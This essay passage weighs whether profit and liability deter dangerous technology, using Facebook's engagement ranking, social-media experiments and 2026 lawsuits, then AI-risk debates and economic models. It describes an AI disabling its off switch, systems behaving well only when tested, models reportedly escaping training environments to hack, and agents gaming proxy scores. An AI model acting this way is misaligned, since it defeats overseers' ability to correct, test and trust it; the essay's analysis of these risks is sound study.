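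where P is the predicted probability of each action. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of writing a proper comment. The photo scores 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35. A post insulting the user's political party has only a 2% chance of a like, but a 4% chance of an angry face and a 3% chance of a long reply. It scores 0.02 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.12 and goes to the top, although the user is ten times as likely to like the photo.

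### Facebook's change to "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook called this new score "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. According to The Wall Street Journal, Mark Zuckerberg said it was meant to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being, since research suggested that passively watching professional content was bad for them. He also warned that people might spend less time on Facebook as a result. The company had a commercial motive too, because people had been commenting and posting less during 2017. MSI soon helped with this, according to a November 2019 internal note described by KEYT, a Californian broadcaster. The two motives are compatible, and there is no good evidence that anyone at Facebook wanted angrier users.

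Warnings came within months. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook executive to complain that the most divisive material was doing best. One BuzzFeed post about things "almost all white people are guilty of saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, while its articles on self-care and animals did poorly. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported the complaint from documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. Peretti's business depended on Facebook traffic, so he also had a commercial reason to object.

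Facebook's researchers similarly found that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage because it earned comments and reactions, and that misinformation and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares" (quoted in Political Wire, 2021). One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had moved its posts from half negative to 80% negative. The harm therefore came both from software choosing among existing posts and from people who wanted an audience, learned what the software rewarded, and produced more of it.

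Evidence from outside the company is consistent with this but less conclusive. About fourteen months after the change, the tracking firm NewsWhip found that angry reactions dominated many news pages, though Nieman Lab cautioned that divisive topics might have risen anyway. Facebook's defence was that partisan division in America is older than Facebook, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. That is true, but it doesn't answer the finding that parties had changed what they posted in response to the score.

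Facebook did make corrections, but slowly. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* revealed that the company began counting an angry face as worth five likes in 2017. Facebook reduced the weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020, about three years later. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were just as active as before.

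A correction that risked a larger loss of MSI met more resistance. Staff proposed to stop favouring posts that the model predicted would spread through long chains of strangers. Facebook did this for political and health content in 2020, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not extend it if that meant a material loss of MSI. Hagey and Horwitz describe him as resisting the proposed fixes. By then Facebook was treating MSI as a target, although it had introduced the score to improve users' well-being.

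LeCun's prediction that customers will turn down a harmful product is hard to apply here because Facebook's paying customers are advertisers. More than 1,000 of them joined a boycott over hate speech in July 2020, but Facebook's revenue the next quarter was 22% higher than a year earlier. Users can leave, but anyone who leaves alone loses touch with everyone who stays. For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students about TikTok. On average, the students wanted $59 to give up their accounts for four weeks while others kept theirs, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, including them, to give it up together. If those answers are reliable, a product can keep its users even when many of them wish it did not exist.

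### What experiments have found

The most direct way to measure social media's harm is to pay some people to stop using it and compare them with people who continue. Allcott and colleagues did this in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), with about 1,700 Facebook users in the four weeks before the 2018 American elections. Those who deactivated their accounts gained about an hour a day but knew less about the news. They reported slightly better well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

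A much larger experiment before the 2020 election, with about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,600 Instagram users, found even smaller effects. Deactivating Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations compared with deactivating it for only one week. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.04. Participants in these experiments know they have quit, so some of the improvement may come from expecting to feel better. Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Critics replied that he had mixed breaks of a day or so, which may cause withdrawal, with breaks of several weeks.

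These studies can't measure what happens when a whole community starts using social media. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared American colleges that Facebook reached at different times between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations after it arrived. But Facebook had no ranked news feed for most of that period, so engagement ranking can't be responsible for much of the effect.

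Experiments on ranking have produced mixed results. In 2020 Guess and colleagues switched more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. The users spent much less time on the platforms, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not measurably change. This is the best null result in the field. However, Meta had temporarily altered its algorithm around the election to limit misinformation, so the study may understate the usual difference between the two feeds.

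*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2025) tested the proxy more directly, by showing about 800 Twitter users posts that the engagement algorithm had picked for them and posts from a chronological feed. Of the political posts the algorithm picked, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the algorithm's political posts, and said they felt worse about their political opponents after reading them. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) then reordered the feeds of about 1,250 users of X (formerly Twitter) for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. Showing people less hostility towards the other party warmed their feelings about it by about two points on a 100-point scale, and showing them more cooled those feelings by a similar amount.

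Engagement ranking therefore does promote hostile material that users don't particularly want. It is less clear whether this does serious harm. A small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people, and even a tiny effect matters across billions of users. Nearly all the good experiments were done on adults, but most of the lawsuits concern children.

Meta began its own experiment, called Project Mercury, in 2020. According to court filings by school districts suing the company, people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta then stopped the work without publishing it. Meta replied that the method was flawed, and participants' expectations are a real problem in a study like this. But if Meta doubted the result, it could have run a better experiment, and it was better placed to do so than anyone else.

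### The trials of 2026

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury became the first to hold social media companies responsible for a user's mental health problems. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, began using YouTube and Instagram as a small child. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The Daily Journal reported that the jurors split 10–2 on negligence and 9–3 on damages. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July.

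Six million dollars is trivial for two companies that each spend more than $100 billion a year on capital projects, a comparison made in Reuters' *Meta, Google lose US case over social media harm to kids* (2026). But thousands of similar cases are pending, and 3,000 awards of that size would total $18 billion. The companies have since avoided a second verdict of this kind. The next two teenagers chosen for test trials settled or dropped their claims, as did the first school district, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Another trial, with two teenage plaintiffs, began in late October. Meta had settled with one plaintiff days earlier, and it settled with the second two days after jury selection started. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, settled with both on 2 November.

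The states did better. In March a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting how safe its platforms were for young people. In August, a week into a trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay 47 states $17 billion, about a month of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial over teen*). It also agreed to cap the time children can spend on Instagram and Facebook each day, stop sending them notifications during school hours and limit the display of like counts. These changes should all reduce engagement. Meta urged its rivals to adopt similar measures, as one would expect if it feared losing teenagers to other platforms.

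In a separate case in October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a larger penalty, $25 billion, for misleading Facebook users about the privacy of their data. The case arose from the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The state's lawyers had argued that only a fall in the share price would change the company's behaviour. The shares rose 2% after the ruling (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users about*), and Meta said it would appeal.

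The trials are better evidence about incentives than about whether social media harms children in general. A verdict that a product was a "substantial factor" in one person's illness is not scientific proof of wider harm, and companies settle for many reasons. The harm was hard to trace because depression has many causes and doctors do not agree on how to define social media addiction. After a plane crash, the airline and manufacturer involved are known within hours, which is one reason the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast transport with social media. Meta paid its first large sums over teenagers' mental health eight years after the 2018 change, and Instagram and Facebook still rank posts largely by predicted engagement.

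### Why a ranked feed resembles misaligned AI

Unlike MCAS, whose engineers wrote the rule that pushed the 737 MAX's nose down, Facebook's ranking system promoted anger without anyone writing a rule to do so. Engineers specified which actions to predict and how many points each was worth, and the model learned from billions of examples to predict which posts would earn the points. Reading the code beforehand would not have revealed the result, because the preference for divisive posts came from the data and from the way publishers responded. This makes a learned ranking system the closest precursor to misaligned AI among these cases. AI developers have since run into a similar problem with chatbots trained on users' approval.

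The feed also differs from an ordinary malfunction because it succeeded by the company's own measure. MSI raised the number of comments and reactions, and Meta makes money by showing ads to people who keep coming back. Its revenue grew from $41 billion in 2017 to $71 billion in 2019, though MSI can account for at most part of that growth. A developer who judged the system by revenue would have concluded that it was working very well.

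The comparison is limited because the ranking model had no plans, did not know that engineers might change it and could not resist when they did. When Facebook set the weight on angry faces to zero, the change took effect and the feed improved. It was hard to persuade managers to make changes that would reduce engagement, even after their own researchers had told them what was wrong.

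## How the argument was applied to AI and answered, 2018 to 2026

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, made the no-incentive argument about AI five years before LeCun made it at the Munk Debate. He trusted engineers not to be foolish enough to build a machine that would destroy them. In 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that organisations would not give important work to a system that had failed at small jobs. In 2026 Mark Zuckerberg argued that customers and courts would punish a careless company. These arguments rest on different premises, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

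### Pinker and the single-goal machine

Pinker was answering a worry that people usually illustrate with a well-known thought experiment, in which somebody tells a very capable AI to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI takes control of the world's resources, including those people need to stay alive, because that is how to make the most paperclips.

Pinker dismissed this fear in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and again in an essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), where he called such scenarios "self-refuting". He argued that they require people clever enough to design an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require a machine that can work out how to rewire human brains but can't work out what its owner meant. In an email published by the blog Why Evolution Is True in January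 2019, he added that nobody would build a machine with the single goal of making paperclips, because no complex technology pursues one goal regardless of the consequences. He gave the safety guard on his Cuisinart food processor as an example.

Pinker's version relies mainly on the premise that makers learn of the harm in time. His evidence was that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, which fits the history of airliners. But accidents are the easiest kind of harm to trace. Accident statistics don't include a child who lost six IQ points to leaded petrol, and makers were much slower to deal with harm of that kind. Pinker also credited regulations with much of the decline, so his essay offers little support for the view that AI needs no regulation.

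Pinker's advice about a malevolent and tamperproof computer was "Don't build one", and LeCun later took the same position. Erez Firt of the University of Haifa replied to LeCun in Ynetnews' *'Trust me, I'm an AI expert'* (2023) that people have always tried to build things safely but have still produced Chernobyl and baby formula that killed babies.

### Russell's answer

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks AI can be dangerous even when its designers are careful and mean well. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019) he compares the designer of an AI system to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. Nobody can write down everything they care about, so a machine that pursues a written objective will sacrifice things its designer left out whenever that helps meet the objective.

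Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If there is a 1% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, disabling its off switch would raise its chance of delivering the coffee from 99% to 100%. A robot that simply maximises that chance will therefore disable the switch if it can. It would do this without a survival instinct and without its designer intending it.

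In his email, Pinker accused Russell of imagining a technology without obvious safeguards and then announcing that it needs safeguards. "Well, yes; that's the point," Pinker wrote. He noted that Russell saw "reasons for optimism" and had listed five ways people would manage the risk. They therefore agree that AI needs safeguards, but disagree about whether the safeguards will appear without anybody worrying. In *Munk AI debate*, Steven Byrnes drew a comparison with fire safety. Fire departments and fire codes make it rare for fires to spread through cities, so an outsider can reasonably call the problem small, but the head of the fire department can't.

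Pinker's food processor is also an easy case, because anyone can see that a spinning blade will cut fingers. Facebook's engineers had no such warning when they designed the score for "meaningful social interactions". Giving a system more goals helps only if the designer thinks of the right ones. The engineers gave theirs more than a single crude goal, but it still promoted anger because nothing in the score counted against it.

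Pinker had a stronger case when he said that an intelligent machine would understand what people meant. Language models have become good at this, which makes the crudest misunderstandings less likely. But a system can understand a request without pursuing it, just as a con man understands that his victim wants to keep her savings. Pinker himself wrote in the same essay that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He used this point to argue that an intelligent machine need not want power, but it equally implies that the machine need not want what its owner wants.

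### The case from staged adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) has a better answer to Russell, because it doesn't require designers to foresee what will go wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations give a system more consequential work only after it has done well at less consequential work, so a badly designed system would fail while the stakes were low.

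Their example is a robot told to "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible". If it took the instruction literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips. Its owners would then shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone considered putting it in charge of a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor have evidence that organisations are cautious in this way. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods, and they attribute this largely to the difficulty of testing more complex models. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly companies could move to harder driving conditions.

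Safety also seems to have been a commercial advantage in that industry. Waymo, which had a cautious reputation, became the leader, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise was due to close in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety was part of the reason. They may well be right, but they compare only four companies, and by their own account Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, a penalty imposed by regulators rather than customers.

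Another of their examples works against them, because it shows that staged adoption protects people only if the early stages test the ability that matters later. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its predictions were based partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. The early test therefore contained part of the answer, which is why the tool passed it and was adopted for consequential work.

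Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, like Pinker's, depends on makers learning of the harm in time. They also expect harmful systems to be bad for their makers, and write that poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". They do not assume that the people making the decisions will bear enough of the harm to be deterred. They call races to the bottom on safety "historically extremely common" and cite American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and clothing factories, where companies could let other people bear the harm from poor safety until regulation stopped them.

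They also concede that market forces failed in social media, where TikTok put pressure on its competitors to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms, regulators were slow, and people could not easily attribute harms to a product. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. This weakens the no-incentive argument considerably, because it would then hold only for uses whose harms can be traced. It does less damage to their own position, since they want regulation to fill the gaps and oppose only more drastic measures, such as restricting who can have advanced AI.

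Some dangerous uses of AI bypass staged adoption. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Consumers can skip it too. A hospital may test a system for years, but a person can download an assistant in a minute and give it access to a bank account. The risk to each user may be small, but if millions of people use the same assistant, a single fault could affect them all at once.

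AI systems can also cause harm before anyone adopts them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risks to come mainly from using AI rather than developing it. But Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI models escaped their training environments and carried out two hacks. Cautious buyers could not have prevented this.

### Systems that behave well because they are being tested

A more serious objection is that a capable system may pass its early tests because it recognises them as tests. AI researchers call this deceptive alignment, where the system appears to do what its developers want until it has enough power to do something else. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception.

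Some arithmetic shows how much this would weaken the argument from staged adoption. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 new systems would cause serious harm in important work, and that each of the 100 has a 50% chance of being caught at each of five earlier stages. Only about three will get through, alongside the 900 good ones. But if the harmful systems behave well whenever they are tested, all 100 will get through, and the buyer will have learned nothing from the five stages. The failures will then come at the last stage, when the systems can do the most harm.

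The Comet airliner failed in a similar way. The cabin section that de Havilland tested was stronger than the cabins in service, although no deception was involved.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers already test for it, and better AI will help them detect it. Developers can also examine a system's internal workings, which gives them an advantage over a deceptive system. If one still goes undetected, financial controls, safety rules and stronger cybersecurity should limit what it can do.

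This is a reasonable reply, because examining a system's internal workings could reveal deception even if its behaviour is perfect. If inspectors caught nine in ten of the deceptive systems in the example above, ten would remain among 910, or about 1 in 90. But safety would then depend on how good the inspectors were, and deception may be an engineering problem and still be hard to solve. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the value of examining a system depends partly on how much people invest in the methods for doing so. Customers can't see whether a company has made that investment, so a company facing competition has a reason to spend less on it.

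### Inventors who harmed themselves

In his essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, Zuckerberg wondered why people who expect AI to take most jobs and leave humans largely irrelevant would be in a hurry to build it. Their hurry would be even more puzzling if they expected human extinction, which would kill them too. The premise that whoever decides bears enough of the harm therefore looks much stronger here than it does for leaded petrol, where the people in charge bore very little of it.

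Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superhuman AI would kill everyone, had already offered an explanation in the online companion to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They see only a "grain of truth" in the cynical view that each engineer expects somebody else to build it anyway and would like to be rich in the meantime. Elon Musk expressed a similar view in June 2025, when he said that AI was coming whether he built it or not and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. But Yudkowsky and Soares think self-deception matters more. They argue that founders tend to be optimists and that people get used to risks they live with. They also think some executives repeat the arguments about extinction without really expecting it to happen to their own families.

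One response to the argument compares AI developers with bridge engineers, who aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10–25%, which is at least 10,000 times higher.

Yudkowsky and Soares support their explanation with four people who harmed, or may have harmed, themselves:

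- Thomas Midgley got lead poisoning from the additive he insisted was safe.
- Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded.
- Isaac Newton poisoned himself with mercury while practising alchemy.
- Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, was a smoker whose work others used to dispute that cigarettes cause lung cancer. He died of colon cancer.

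These examples are weak as a group. Fisher did not invent the cigarette, and smoking probably didn't kill him. Yudkowsky and Soares say that long-term smokers get colon cancer 39% more often than non-smokers. Even if smoking causes the whole difference, it accounts for only 28% of the cases among those smokers (39 of every 139). Valier died in an accident in a field that everyone knew was dangerous, and his apprentice later developed better precautions, as LeCun would predict. Newton had no customers, investors or rivals, so we can learn little about companies from his case.

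Midgley is the best example, because he kept promoting leaded petrol after it had made him ill, and he had a lot to gain from believing it was safe. But Yudkowsky and Soares chose all four people because their cases had gone wrong. A fair count would also include General Electric and Westinghouse, which refused to risk a nuclear accident they thought very unlikely. The examples show that intelligent people can deceive themselves about a danger to their own lives, but not how often they do.

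Cheng, Raina and Xiong's study of 400 managers in mortgage securitisation provides better evidence. It covers a whole group instead of a few famous victims, and many of the managers bet their own money on houses near the peak of the market. However, they were risking their savings rather than their lives, and it is hard to tell an honest mistake from self-deception. Still, the study shows that a mistaken belief can be common throughout a profession that profits from it.

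If self-deception is common, it weakens the premise that makers learn of the harm in time, even when the evidence is available. In the inequality p × s × H > G, the maker's estimate of the danger, p, is supposed to be independent of the gain, G. But if people more readily believe a product is safe when it is profitable, p falls as G rises. A larger gain then encourages a company to go ahead both because it stands to gain more and because the danger seems smaller.

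### Zuckerberg and Huang on market forces

In early September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Amodei then published a plan to slow the development of the most advanced AI. It called for giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, for government regulation, and for coordination between companies and eventually between rival countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general idea.

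Zuckerberg did not. In a post on X on 15 September, Zuckerberg (2026) argued that every AI company already has both the incentive and the ability to develop its models safely. He gave three reasons:

- People won't want to use agents that don't do what they ask.
- Companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm.
- Trust and alignment are becoming the capabilities that set models apart, so "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind".

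He gave the example of Meta's AI agent, Muse, which the company had delayed by several months to work on safety and security, without asking its competitors to do the same. Later that month he told NBC News that there was "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right", according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

This is the most complete version of the argument, because it gives a reason for almost every premise. A harmful system is bad for its maker because it makes users unhappy, and liability makes the company bear some of the cost. Zuckerberg also addresses rivals, which LeCun hardly discussed. He argues that a reckless company would lose its own customers rather than take those of a cautious one. The post gives no reason to think that companies will discover the harm in time.

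The claim about users is plausible for faults they can see. People will quickly abandon an agent that books the wrong flight, and much sooner than they would a social network, because their friends don't have to leave with them. But an agent that does what its user asks can still harm somebody else. A restaurant owner who tells an agent to write fifty bad reviews of the restaurant next door will be pleased when it obeys. Users also can't easily tell an agent that shares their goals from one that behaves well only while they are watching.

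The Muse delay is evidence that a company will give up some revenue to fix problems it has found. But it is a fairly easy test, because Meta expected to release the product a few months later. A harder test would be a profitable system with a fault nobody knew how to fix.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, made a similar argument on the same day at a conference in San Francisco. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported him as saying that "the market forces are already there" and that no new laws or regulations were necessary. He said that a company that notices its product is unsafe should pause and fix it, but that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety false.

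Huang's version assumes that the company will notice the danger and be better off pausing. He did not explain what would happen if most of the harm fell on other people, or if a competitor carried on. Nvidia also sells more chips when its customers move faster, which doesn't make Huang wrong but does mean he isn't neutral.

Altman directly contradicted Huang when he wrote that safety measures such as monitoring "have significant costs." He also wrote that AI progress should be slower than it could be. If he is right, a company that takes these measures gives up some speed, and its rivals can gain by skipping them. A slowdown might serve Altman's and Amodei's own interests by protecting companies that are already ahead. But their willingness to accept one suggests that they don't expect each company's own incentives to be enough to prevent dangerous AI.

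Musk proposed a different use of competition, in which companies would have a week or two to test one another's models before release. Competitors, he said, "have an incentive to keep the others honest". This would help with the premise that Zuckerberg's post neglects, since rivals want to find faults that a company may not want to find in its own model. But the proposal would need a rule or an agreement, because no company gains by handing over its model unless the others do the same.

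In *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) criticised Zuckerberg's record as well as his argument, pointing out that Zuckerberg had spent the 2010s building social networks that spread political extremism and got teenagers hooked. That history is relevant because Facebook also faced competition, lawsuits and the risk of losing users, yet took about three years to stop rewarding angry reactions. It isn't decisive, because users can judge an agent's mistakes more easily than the gradual effects of a news feed.

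Anthropic has tried to start a "race to the top", in which its high standards force competitors to match them. Yank-Jacobs's other objection is that companies that try to be careful may fall behind if a major competitor can gain ground by putting speed first. He argues that Meta's recent models are now good enough to create that pressure. Zuckerberg predicts instead that the careless company will fall behind. Zuckerberg is more likely to be right if customers can see a product's faults before they choose it; otherwise, Yank-Jacobs is.

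## Economic models of when profit discourages a dangerous product

A careless AI company might lose its customers or take its rivals' customers, depending partly on who bears the harm and how large it could be. Economic models suggest that profit discourages a dangerous product fairly well when the harm falls on customers who can foresee it and the maker could afford to pay for it. Profit is a poor deterrent when a product has a small chance of causing an enormous loss, even if every firm is rational and knows the odds.

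### A $10 billion gain and a $10 trillion risk

Suppose a firm would gain $10 billion by releasing an AI system that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The firm owns only $200 billion, so it can't pay more than that. Its expected cost is 1% of $200 billion, or $2 billion, which is less than its gain, so it releases the system. The expected cost to society is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion, which is ten times the firm's gain.

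In the inequality p × s × H > G, this firm's share of the harm, s, is only 2%. It would hold back only if it thought the chance of disaster was above 5%, whereas a firm that bore all of the harm would hold back at anything above 0.1%.

Now suppose the builder cares about everyone's losses as much as its own, but thinks there is a 90% chance that a rival will create the same risk if it holds back. Holding back then has only a 10% chance of preventing the risk, so the builder attributes just $10 billion of expected loss to its own choice, which equals the gain. If the chance of a rival stepping in were 95%, the expected loss would be $5 billion, less than the gain, and even this builder would go ahead.

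The example assumes that the firm knows the true probability, cares only about its average result, and would have to hand over everything it owns after a disaster. A firm that feared ruin would be more cautious, as General Electric and Westinghouse were before the Price-Anderson Act. The example also leaves out customers' gains. If customers gained another $200 billion, releasing the system would be worth the risk on these figures.

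The calculation about the rival assumes that the rival would release its system only if the firm held back. If instead the rival has a 90% chance of releasing a system whatever the firm does, and the two systems fail independently, the firm's release raises the chance of disaster from 0.9% to about 1.9% and adds about $99 billion of expected loss. "Somebody else will do it anyway" is a good excuse only if holding back would just change who takes the risk. Real AI companies are probably between these two cases, because several release systems at once but those systems may share the same flaws.

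### Firms that can't pay for the harm they cause

Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it can't pay everything a court might order it to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out that someone who owns $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. An electricity company with $100 million may therefore build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and may also spend too little on running it safely.

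In Shavell's model, a firm can spend an amount x on care, which reduces the probability of an accident, p(x). If the accident would cost L, the best level of care for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x) × L.

A firm whose assets, y, are smaller than L minimises x + p(x) × y instead. Suppose the AI firm in the example could cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.9% by spending $1 billion on safety work. This would save society $10 billion in expected damage but save the firm only $200 million, so the firm would not spend the money.

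That result assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If courts would treat the safety work as required, the firm could avoid its whole expected cost of $2 billion by spending $1 billion on that work, so the spending would be worthwhile. Shavell finds that a negligence rule therefore gives judgment-proof firms a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does.

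Under a negligence rule, however, the firm owes nothing for the remaining 0.9% risk once it has done the required work, so it releases the system even though the expected damage is still $90 billion. Courts would also have to decide how much care was enough, which is hard for a new technology.

### Why knowing about the danger may not be enough

The firm in Shavell's model cares only about money, whereas the people who run AI companies presumably also want humanity to survive. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, argues that this wish would not reliably stop them from building dangerous AI.

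Grace imagines someone deciding whether to deploy the largest AI model yet, who thinks there is a 1% chance that it threatens humanity. Cancelling the project would badly damage their career. If they value humanity's future ten times as much as their career, a 1% chance of losing that future is as bad to them as losing a tenth of their career. They deploy the model if cancelling would set their career back by more than a tenth.

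Customers can reason in the same way. In another of Grace's examples, a client can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. The client believes that AI lawyers are gradually taking power away from people, and dislikes this. But one legal case makes almost no difference, so the client hires the AI and saves $9,900. This is a problem for LeCun's prediction that customers will turn down a machine that puts them at risk, because the risk here comes from everyone's purchases combined.

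The argument is strongest when the harm arrives late. Grace expects that in many scenarios a catastrophe would take decades to unfold, and points out that people commonly care much less about future strangers than about themselves today. If the disaster might come within a few years, the 1% risk includes a 1% chance that the decision-maker and their children will die. Few people would knowingly accept that for a job. But this fear deters them much less if they expect a rival to take the same risk, because cancelling the project would then leave them in nearly as much danger.

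AI Impacts gives examples but no measurements, so its work does not establish how many developers would reason this way. The examples do show that a developer can understand the danger, sincerely want to avoid extinction, and still have a reason to proceed.

### How prices can restrain a misaligned agent

The economist Gabor Pinter, of the Bank for International Settlements, has studied whether markets would discourage an AI agent from misusing its owner's resources. This is a different question from whether a firm would release a dangerous product. Pinter starts with many competing firms, each of which owns a fixed amount of AI capacity, and the model then runs as follows:

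1. Each firm's AI agent spends some of the capacity on useful work and diverts the rest to raising a proxy score, such as the number of evaluation tests it passes.
2. The owner, who can't control this choice, hires workers to go with the useful AI work and produces goods.
3. A disaster that affects every firm may then destroy part of what they have produced. It becomes more likely as agents across the economy divert more capacity.

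Pinter assumes that the agent pursues both the firm's profit and the proxy score. If it diverts an amount b, it chooses b to maximise

m × profit + f(b),

where f(b) is the proxy score and m is the share of profit that the firm can expect to keep, given the chance of a disaster. Each extra unit of diverted capacity adds less to the score than the one before. The agent therefore diverts capacity until another unit would cost more in expected profit than it would add to the score.

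In the result most favourable to markets, prices then restrain the agents. If they all divert more capacity from useful work, firms have less useful AI work for their staff to build on, so they want fewer staff and wages fall. Another unit of useful AI work then earns more, because such work is scarcer and the labour that goes with it is cheaper. In Pinter's main illustration, halving the useful capacity reduces output by only 13% but makes the next unit of useful work 74% more valuable. This gives an agent that cares about profit a stronger reason to return to useful work.

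The risk of a shared disaster weakens this restraint. Pinter assumes that a disaster destroys the firms' income but does not affect the proxy scores, because an agent can get credit for passing a test even if its firm is later ruined. As diversion makes disaster more likely, m falls, so profit counts for less in the agents' choices and they divert even more.

These two forces can leave the same economy with two stable outcomes. The first row of the table comes from Pinter's illustration, and the other two follow from its assumptions:

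| | Low diversion | High diversion |
|---|---|---|
| AI capacity diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Chance of a shared disaster | 14% | 99% |
| Share of profit that firms expect to keep | 86% | 2% |

If the agents expect little diversion, useful work looks profitable and they divert little. If they expect a lot, they see hardly any profit to protect and concentrate on their scores. There is also an unstable balance point at 35%, where a small error in expectations would push the economy away.

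Pinter chose those numbers, which include a disaster that destroys 99% of output, to show that two outcomes are possible. To get more plausible numbers, Pinter had each of four language models make three assessments of 10,000 imaginary software firms over one year. The central estimates from each of the twelve assessments allow only one outcome, in which agents divert 1–7% of capacity and the chance of a shared disaster is between 0.1% and 1.3%. The risk of disaster raises diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points, so on these estimates the feedback that could produce the bad outcome is very weak.

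This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the parameters are language models' guesses about how AI agents would behave. Pinter acknowledges that the low diversion was largely an input, because the models had estimated how much agents would divert if there were no shared risk. Two of the 36 scenarios the models proposed imply disaster probabilities of 68% and 83%. When Pinter combined values from within one model's ranges, the two stable outcomes returned.

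Prices also restrain an agent only if it cares about profit, so an agent that pursued only its proxy score would ignore them. AI systems have gamed their tests in practice, but this doesn't show how much weight they would give to an owner's profit. The central estimates also assume that 80–90% of income would survive a disaster, so they have little bearing on extinction.

Even when prices restrain the agents, firms may buy too much AI, because each owner treats the chance of a shared disaster as fixed although every firm's purchases slightly increase it. In one of Pinter's illustrations, people would be best off with 14% less AI capacity than firms install. Moving a little money from buying capacity to checking the agents' work would also help. But the overinvestment result does not always hold. When Pinter divides the economy into two industries, more AI in one can make useful work in the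 other more valuable and reduce diversion there. A charge on AI capacity can then do good in one industry and harm in the other.

### When competition makes products safer

Many firms rent a language model instead of owning one, so both the provider and its customers can pay to make it safer. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. An agency's reputation suffers if the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. In Tsoy's model, the provider first decides how much safety training to do and then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for travellers.

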